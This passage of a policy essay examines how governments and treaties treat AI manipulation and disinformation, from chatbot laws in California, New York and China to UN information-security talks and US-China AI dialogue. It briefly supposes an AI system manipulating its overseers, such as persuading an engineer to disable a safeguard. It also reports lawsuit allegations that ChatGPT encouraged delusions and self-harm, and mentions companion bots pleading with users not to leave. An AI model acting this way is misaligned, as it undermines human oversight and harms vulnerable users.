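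Ofcom's Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) is the most cautious. It wrote in October that overreacting to disinformation may threaten free expression more than disinformation does. The committee suggested calling disinformation "deceptions" and misinformation "mistakes", since few people would expect a regulator to stop everyone on the internet from making mistakes. It still supports protecting people from specific harms, including fraud and foreign interference.

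Rycroft's review distinguishes legitimate foreign influence, which is open, from interference, which is usually covert. But it also recommends banning all foreign-funded political advertisements online. The ban would apply even to a Canadian charity that put its name on an advertisement about British climate policy, so it would need a justification other than preventing secrecy, such as the view that only people with a stake in a country should be allowed to pay to influence its politics. Many democracies accept that view for campaign donations.

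### Companion chatbots in California and New York

The American states that regulate companion chatbots are mainly concerned with suicide and children. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 in October 2025. The law applies to AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations, but exempts customer service bots and most video game characters. New York's law took effect a few weeks later.

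| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force since | 1 January 2026 | 5 November 2025 |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI | When a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human, and always for users known to be minors | At the start of a conversation, at most once a day, and every three hours after that |
| Reminders to take a break | Every three hours, for users known to be minors | None |
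| Suicide and self-harm | A published procedure, including referral to crisis services | A procedure for detecting signs of danger and referring users to crisis services |
| Who can enforce it | An injured user, who can claim $1,000 per violation or actual damages, whichever is greater | The state's attorney general, who can seek up to $15,000 a day |

Neither law bans manipulation. A companion chatbot in California can legally beg an adult not to log off, as long as the adult knows it is artificial. An early version of SB 243 would have required companies to take reasonable steps against unpredictable rewards, which slot machines use to keep people playing, but lawmakers removed it. China's Measures on human-like interaction services go further by forbidding chatbots from holding back users who want to leave.

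The disclosure rules are also weak protection against persuasion, because experiments have found that people who know they are talking to AI still change their minds. The rules on self-harm are more useful. A company has to decide in advance what its chatbot will do when a user talks about suicide, and in California it has to publish the procedure, so parents and researchers can point out faults before they contribute to a death.

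### Suing OpenAI

Lawyers can also use older laws against chatbots. According to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, following a suit by Florida in June. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and either helped users towards suicide or violence or failed to discourage them. OpenAI says it has industry-leading protections for different ages and wants to work with the states.

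A court can decide the allegation about safety without defining manipulation. It can compare what OpenAI told the public about ChatGPT with what the company knew at the time, as it would in a case about a car or a drug. The allegations about suicide and violence raise harder questions about causation. In one private suit that Singer and Sheehan describe, the plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT encouraged the delusions of a Connecticut man who killed his mother and himself. A court might have to decide how much the chatbot worsened an illness he may already have had.

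OpenAI is also likely to argue that the US Constitution protects chatbot output as free speech. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept a similar argument early in the case Sewell Setzer's mother brought against Character.AI and Google. The companies later settled, so no higher court ruled on the question. Settlements can compensate families, but they leave other developers unsure what the law requires.

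### Lawsuits or assessment in advance

Singer and Sheehan see the American and Chinese rules as two large experiments. California gives companies considerable freedom in how they prevent harm and holds them liable if they fail. China prescribes more of the precautions, and its internet regulator checks compliance. Singer and Sheehan suggest that liability may work best for continuing harm to individuals, and detailed technical rules for larger threats, but stress that nobody has tested either model on a large scale. The difference fits Xin Yanyan's argument that American rules, unlike Chinese ones, treat relationships with AI mainly as a private matter.

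Assessing a product before release can miss rare harms. Suppose a companion chatbot drives one user in 100,000 to self-harm. A company that tested it on 1,000 people would have about a 1% chance of seeing a case. With ten million users, there would be about 100 cases. Lawsuits would bring these to light and give the company a reason to fix the product, but only after users had been harmed.

Lawsuits are a poor way to find harm that nobody notices, such as a chatbot's slight political slant. A regulator that tests chatbots before release might find the slant, but China's regulator would probably approve a slant that favours the government. An American plaintiff can sue without the government's agreement, which is an important safeguard if the government likes what the chatbot says.

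The two methods can work together. A regulator could require companies to test for dependence and publish the results, which injured users could then use in court. California has taken a small step in this direction by requiring companies, from July 2027, to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services.

### Psychological defence in Sweden and NATO

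The rules described so far protect elections, public debate and consumers, but some Western institutions speak openly of defending minds. Sweden has had a Psychological Defence Agency since January 2022, and the country had a board for psychological defence for most of the Cold War. According to the House of Lords Library, the agency identifies and analyses misleading information aimed at Sweden, helps other public bodies counter it, and works to make the population more resilient. Both Rycroft and the Foreign Affairs Committee cite the agency as an example for Britain.

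The agency's work resembles the Russian concept of psychological security in more than name. Both concern the whole population and are connected to national defence. The Swedish tradition includes maintaining people's will to defend the country. The government wants people to have this state of mind, and a pacifist's sincere arguments might weaken it.

The main difference is that the Swedish agency must protect the free formation of opinion as well as Sweden's independence, so treating the pacifist as a threat would undermine its own purpose. It also concentrates on foreign actors. The Russian definition, by contrast, refers only to "negative" influence and does not mention free opinion. A mission statement cannot prevent abuse by itself, but Sweden also has independent courts and newspapers that can object if the agency starts to judge domestic politics.

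NATO's military planners use language closer to that of Russia and China. Allied Command Transformation, the NATO command that develops new ideas about warfare, describes cognitive warfare as activities that affect attitudes and behaviour by influencing, protecting or disrupting cognition. This definition covers both attack and defence. Like Russia's information security doctrine of 2000, it applies to individuals, groups and whole populations. A study the command sponsored in 2020 described the human brain as a battlefield of the twenty-first century.

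Chinese authors who say that the West also practises cognitive warfare can therefore cite a NATO text. The text doesn't prove that NATO runs large campaigns of this kind, because military planners write about many things that armed forces cannot yet do or never will. The same caution applies to Chinese military essays. Western analysts who treat an essay in a Chinese army newspaper as a plan of attack can hardly object when Chinese analysts read NATO's publications the same way.

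### The American withdrawal

In 2025 the United States closed most of the federal offices that had worked against foreign disinformation. The attorney general disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force in February. In April, Secretary of State Marco Rubio shut the State Department's office for countering foreign information manipulation and accused its predecessor of censoring Americans. In August the director of national intelligence announced plans to wind down the Foreign Malign Influence Center.

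The accusation had some basis. The State Department had given money to the Global Disinformation Index, a British organisation that also published a list of the riskiest American news sites, most of them conservative. The department said its grant was for work abroad. Critics also argued that officials had pressed platforms to remove lawful posts about Covid-19 and elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected a case about these requests because the plaintiffs had not shown that the requests caused the removals they complained of. The court did not decide whether the requests were proper.

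These are good reasons to strictly limit contact between officials and platforms, but weaker reasons to close offices that traced foreign operations, because a fake Iranian account can be exposed without removing an American's post. Private companies such as OpenAI still publish reports on foreign campaigns, but they choose what to reveal and cannot use the government's intelligence.

Jankowicz (2026), in *The UK Gets Serious About Countering Disinformation*, sees the same fight beginning over Burnham's new centre. She has a personal stake because she led the Disinformation Governance Board, which the US Department of Homeland Security created in 2022 and closed within months after opponents called it a "Ministry of Truth". She says there is no evidence that the British centre will censor anyone, but she thinks Burnham should have said what it would not do and should not have used the amplification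 of far-right narratives as an example. An explicit promise not to interfere with domestic speech would have given critics a commitment to hold him to.

The dispute has also divided Western governments. In December 2025 the State Department barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who helped create the Digital Services Act, from entering the United States. It also barred four people from European organisations that campaign against online hate and disinformation. American officials accused all five of trying to censor American views. This accusation treats regulators as the manipulators and the people whose posts are removed as their victims.

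That makes it hard to speak of one Western framing. An EU official may see a coordinated foreign campaign as an attack on democracy, while an American official may see the European response that way. There is no single American view either, because state attorneys general are suing OpenAI over the harm its chatbot does to users while federal officials have given up much of the work against foreign campaigns. Russian and Chinese diplomats can cite these real disagreements as evidence that the West is divided about manipulation.

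## The dispute in international negotiations

Russia and China want international rules on "information security", while Western governments prefer to negotiate about "cybersecurity". Meyer (2015) explains in *Seizing the Diplomatic Initiative to Control Cyber Conflict* that the choice matters because Western countries generally want an open and secure internet without limits on content, whereas Russia and China see content as a key part of the "information space" they want to protect.

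Suppose an exiled journalist in Berlin runs a website about corruption in Uzbekistan. A cybersecurity treaty might forbid Uzbekistan from hacking the site and require Germany to stop criminals on its territory from attacking Uzbek banks. A treaty on information security might also let Uzbekistan demand that Germany silence the journalist, because the articles undermine trust in the Uzbek government. Both treaties would apply in the same way if the journalist replaced the website with a chatbot.

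### From the first resolution to a regional treaty

Russia introduced the first United Nations resolution on information security in 1998. The General Assembly adopted it without a vote, according to UNODA (2019), the UN's disarmament office. The resolution, *Developments in the field of information and telecommunications* (UN General Assembly, 1999), expresses concern about threats to international stability and about criminals and terrorists, but does not mention psychological influence. It invites governments to submit their views on several questions, including the definition of "basic notions related to information security", which they still disagree about.

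Russia gave its own answer the following year in a list of threats that included "unauthorized transboundary influence through information", quoted in McKune (2015), *An Analysis of the International Code of Conduct for Information Security*. Read literally, this phrase covers any foreign radio programme that a government has not approved. McKune connects the proposals to Vladislav Sherstyuk, a former KGB officer who was also responsible for drafting Russia's information security doctrine of 2000.

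These ideas made little progress at the UN but gained support in the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation, whose members signed the *Agreement on Cooperation in Ensuring International Information Security* in June 2009. The treaty lists six main threats. Western governments would recognise some of them, such as cybercrime and damage to infrastructure. The fifth is the spread of information harmful to other states' political and economic systems or their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment".

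According to an annex, this threat can come from states, organisations or individuals, and it includes "distorting the picture" of a country's political system, policies or values. The word "distorting" may not protect accurate reporting, because the treaty names nobody to decide what is distorted and leaves disputes to consultations between the governments. The treaty defines information war as a confrontation between states, so a lone blogger can't wage one but can still be a source of the fifth threat.

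### The codes of conduct

In September 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed similar rules for all states in the *International Code of Conduct for Information Security* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2011). States that accepted the code would help one another suppress material that encourages terrorism, separatism or extremism, or that "undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability". They would respect freedom of information only "on the premise of complying with relevant national laws and regulations".

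Meyer considers making the code voluntary a clever choice, because American governments dislike treaties that need the Senate's approval. He is more critical of the wording, because a government might regard hosting an opposition group's website as a "hostile activity", and almost anything could count as undermining a country's spiritual environment. The code also asked states not to spread "information weapons" but did not define the term, so Meyer wonders whether an online subscription to a critical magazine would qualify.

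Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan joined the original sponsors in proposing a revised code, which they sent to the UN with their *Letter dated 9 January 2015* (United Nations, 2015). The new text dropped the ban on information weapons and replaced the reference to national laws with one to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. McKune objects that the sponsors quoted mainly the part of the Covenant that allows governments to restrict expression. The UN's Human Rights Committee requires such restrictions to be necessary and proportionate, and has warned governments against making restriction the norm. The code also omitted privacy, two years after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of American surveillance.

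Grigsby (2015), in *Will China and Russia's Updated Code of Conduct Get More Traction*, found similar selective quotation elsewhere in the code. The code repeats a UN expert group's remark that states could develop more norms over time, but omits the group's conclusion that existing international law already applies online. He thought the changes were meant to win over developing countries that wanted the internet's economic benefits but feared its disruptive power.

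The sponsors had a reasonable case on some points. American companies dominated the internet, and Snowden's documents made it harder to dismiss complaints that Washington exploited this position. The code's limits would also have applied to Russian and Chinese operations abroad. But the code would have burdened democracies more, because they would have had to act against their own journalists and exiles, while governments that already censored their media would have given up little at home. The General Assembly never adopted the code.

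### Interference and international law

Western governments often reply that existing law is enough, but that law prohibits less foreign influence than Russia and China would like. The International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that intervention in another state's affairs is unlawful when it uses coercion over choices that the state has a right to make freely, as CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* explains. It is hard to call a foreign chatbot coercive if it persuades voters with arguments. Lawyers could argue that large-scale deception also takes away a free choice, but that claim is less settled.

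Non-binding UN texts go further. A 1981 declaration, reproduced on Refworld, denies states any right to interfere in one another's affairs "in any form or for any reason whatsoever". It also says states have a right and duty to combat false or distorted news that can be seen as interference. A Russian-backed General Assembly resolution of December 2018 repeated this almost word for word.

The resolution passed by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's voting record. The United States and the members of the European Union voted against it. The resolution also created a new working group, and its sentence on news imposed no duty because it was in the preamble. Many states supported both this resolution and a competing American one. The vote is therefore not a clear measure of how many governments want to police foreign news.

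### Limits abroad and limits at home

Russian and Chinese officials argue that Western states apply a double standard by rejecting international limits on influence while restricting foreign influence at home. Britain can imprison people for foreign interference, and the EU imposes sanctions for information manipulation. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU also banned the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik from broadcasting in its territory.

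Western governments usually defend these rules by saying that they target deceptive behaviour, not opinions. This defence works for fake accounts but not for RT, which viewers knew was Russian. The EU argued more convincingly that RT was a tool of a government at war and broadcast propaganda for that war, which the Covenant requires states to prohibit. The EU's General Court upheld the ban in July 2022, but the ban still limited what willing viewers could watch.

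Western states have also used covert influence. Reuters (2024) reported in *Pentagon ran secret anti-vax campaign to undermine China during pandemic* that the American military had used fake accounts to turn Filipinos against a Chinese vaccine. It would be hard to define manipulation in a way that covered the Russian campaigns in Latin America but not this one.

The EU stopped RT from broadcasting in Europe but did not require Russia to silence anyone in Moscow. The 2011 code, however, would have asked governments to help suppress speech in their own countries because it bothered another government. The charge of a double standard is therefore fair when Western governments block open foreign media or run fake accounts, but it is weaker as an argument for the code.

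Russia and China also have a double standard. PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests* says Russia's declared aims include countering foreign states' use of technology for interference, and *The new Chinese doctrine of non-intervention* quotes a speech in which President Xi Jinping praised mutual non-interference. Yet OpenAI has traced covert campaigns to operators in both countries.

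### The United Nations process since 2025

A UN working group on digital security finished its work in July 2025 with a report that all participating states accepted. A major result was the first permanent UN forum on the subject, which diplomats call the Global Mechanism (Meyer 2026, *Global Cyber Security*). Otherwise, the group mostly postponed its disagreements. According to Digital Watch's *UN OEWG concludes, paving way for permanent cybersecurity mechanism*, Western states wanted to carry out existing voluntary norms first, while Russia wanted to work towards binding rules.

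Both sides have tried to keep some subjects out of the negotiations. Russia and China argued that ordinary cybercrime did not belong in talks about international peace, while the United States and the EU wanted to include it because criminals often work with states. Governments divided along different lines over disinformation. Nigeria, speaking for the African Group, warned that deepfakes and manipulated content could disrupt political transitions and recovery after wars, while China worried that governments would politicise accusations of disinformation.

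The Global Mechanism held its first full session from 20 to 24 July 2026. In the debate on threats, recorded in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Algeria listed "disinformation and propaganda campaigns" alongside ransomware. South Africa wanted the December meetings to cover misinformation, disinformation and "malinformation", a term that usually means true information used to cause harm. The EU's statement was about attacks on hospitals and other infrastructure, and about states that hide behind criminals and private companies, but it didn't mention disinformation.

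Iran's speech the next day, also in the United Nations transcripts, came closest to the vocabulary of cognitive security. Its delegate said the United States and Israel had combined military attacks with "disinformation and cognitive operations" and had manipulated Instagram, X and Telegram to incite violence. Iran wanted the forum to take up threats that earlier reports had left out. New Zealand wanted the forum to discuss AI only where it affects cybersecurity, because other UN bodies already deal with its other aspects.

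Support for discussing harmful content therefore goes well beyond Russia, China and Iran. South Africa is a democracy. A government recovering from a civil war may have good reason to fear forged videos. Even Italy, which supported the EU's statement, complained of hybrid campaigns aimed at destabilising its "national, political, economic, and social life". Its wording resembles that of the 2011 code, although Italy was speaking mainly about cyberattacks.

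Two smaller groups will discuss the details from 7 to 11 December 2026, according to Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* (2026). One deals with general issues and the other with helping countries improve their security. Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky* notes that states created the groups because earlier meetings had left little time for technical detail. In July, China said there was no agreement on the first group's topics and objected to letting the chair choose the topics with the most support.

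Russia pressed again for binding agreements at the July session. The Russian association NAIIS's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) recommends drawing on a proposed UN convention on international information security. But the forum works by consensus, so any determined state can block such a treaty, just as Russia or China can block a Western proposal.

### What the AI declarations cover

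Newer texts on AI repeat the same disagreement, often in the same words. China's Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi announced in October 2023, opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation or intervening in other countries' internal affairs. Because the initiative lists manipulation and disinformation separately, a campaign might count as manipulation even if all its claims were true. The passage concerns respect for other states' sovereignty, so it offers little help to citizens whose own government manipulates opinion. The initiative also asks companies to obey local law when they offer AI products abroad. For an American chatbot in China, that would include the duty to uphold socialist core values.

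The BRICS leaders' statement on AI, issued in Rio de Janeiro in July 2025, had to satisfy Brazil and India as well as China and Russia. It gives the UN the central role in governing AI, stresses each country's right to make its own rules, and expresses concern about false content made with AI. A government could cite its right to make its own rules to defend almost any national law, whether the law restricted fraudsters or critics.

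The UN's Global Digital Compact of September 2024 uses the term "information integrity". It recognises that technology can enable the "manipulation of and interference with information" in ways that harm societies and individuals. The Chinese initiative, by contrast, describes interference with a state. The Compact's remedies include media literacy, independent media, and labels for AI-generated material. This approach is close to epistemic security, but the Compact leaves open who judges whether information has integrity.

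When the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, which includes the Compact, Russia proposed a last-minute amendment against UN intervention in states' domestic affairs. The Republic of Congo, speaking for African states, moved to take no action on the amendment, and the motion passed by 143 votes to 7, with 15 abstentions. Many of the governments that backed the motion support non-interference in principle, so they probably voted for it to avoid reopening the whole agreement.

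The Council of Europe's AI convention, a treaty that opened for signature the same month, comes closest to protecting individual judgement. Its parties must take measures to protect democratic processes, including people's "ability to freely form opinions". A government's own chatbot could violate this principle as easily as a foreign one. But the convention leaves much of the detail to each country, and its parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security.

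| Text | Main concern about influence | What it mainly protects |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese initiative, 2023 | Manipulated opinion, disinformation and interference | States' sovereignty and social order |
| Global Digital Compact, 2024 | Manipulation of information | Societies, individuals and access to reliable information |
| Council of Europe convention, 2024 | Damage to democratic processes | People's ability to form opinions and take part in debate |
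| BRICS statement, 2025 | False content made with AI | Reliable information and national control over rules |

### The talks of 2026

The United States and China now discuss AI directly, but their public commitments do not cover persuasion. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington announced a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account that AI should always stay under human control.

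US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this. The two governments might therefore remember the agreement differently.

On 30 November 2026 British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes four subjects: human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial use. Persuasion is not among them, although governments could decide to include manipulation in the risks to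 be disclosed.

Requiring human control does little to prevent propaganda, because people usually direct it. The operators of the Iranian accounts that posed as Scottish nationalists could have met a strict requirement for human oversight. Human control would matter more as a principle if an AI system manipulated the people supervising it, for example by persuading an engineer to switch off a safeguard. Governments that can't agree about propaganda might still agree to test AI systems for this kind of manipulation, since none wants its own officials to lose control of them.

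### What states could agree on

Fraud is the easiest subject to agree on, because victims lose money whatever their government's ideology. The 2009 Shanghai agreement lists fraud and child pornography as cybercrimes. The UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, requires its parties to criminalise online fraud, child sexual abuse material and the grooming of children. The fraud offence can apply to a criminal who uses AI to clone the voice of a victim's relative, even though the convention doesn't define manipulation.

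Russia had proposed that treaty, and its 2021 draft included crimes related to extremism. Negotiators left these out, which helped Western governments accept the result. More than 60 countries, including Russia, China and Britain, signed the convention in Hanoi in October 2025. Even with the narrow list of crimes, human rights groups still object to the powers the convention gives police to collect and share data.

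Child protection could go somewhat further. China and California both regulate how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide and require reminders for children who use companion apps. An international standard could include these measures and ban chatbots from stopping children who want to log off. It would have to define harm narrowly, because a promise to shield children from harmful ideas would bring back the dispute over content. Russia, for example, has used child protection to justify its laws against "propaganda" for same-sex relationships.

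Agreement on labels for AI-generated images and video is also realistic. China and the EU already require them in many cases, and the Global Digital Compact encourages them. Governments would mainly have to agree on technical standards, including how much the hidden data in a file reveals about the person who made it. If that data identified users, it could expose dissidents as well as forgers. Labels would not reveal who paid for a campaign, and experiments suggest that they do little to make content less persuasive.

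Incident channels require even less agreement about values. If a forged video showed a Chinese general announcing an attack on Taiwan, an American official could call Beijing to ask whether the video was real before anyone moved troops. The UN already has a directory of national contacts for digital security incidents, which Russia wants to improve. A government might lie, but it would have a strong interest in preventing a war it did not want.

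A ban on secretly posing as another country's citizens would be harder to achieve, though in principle it could suit both sides. It would cover the fake Scots and the American accounts in the Philippines without limiting open criticism. But intelligence agencies would be reluctant to give up such methods, and investigators often can't prove which government is responsible. Iran already complains of "fabricated attribution". Russia and China would also get less than they have asked for, because foreign journalists could still criticise them under their own names.

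Negotiators could leave the disagreement unresolved by agreeing to a general promise not to use AI to manipulate public opinion. A European official might read this as a ban on fake accounts, while a Chinese official might think it also covers an accurate foreign history of the Communist Party. Such a promise could do more harm than no agreement, because a government could cite it to justify blocking the history or jailing its translator. McKune warned of the same danger in 2015, writing that presenting the code of conduct as an international consensus could weaken existing human rights protections.
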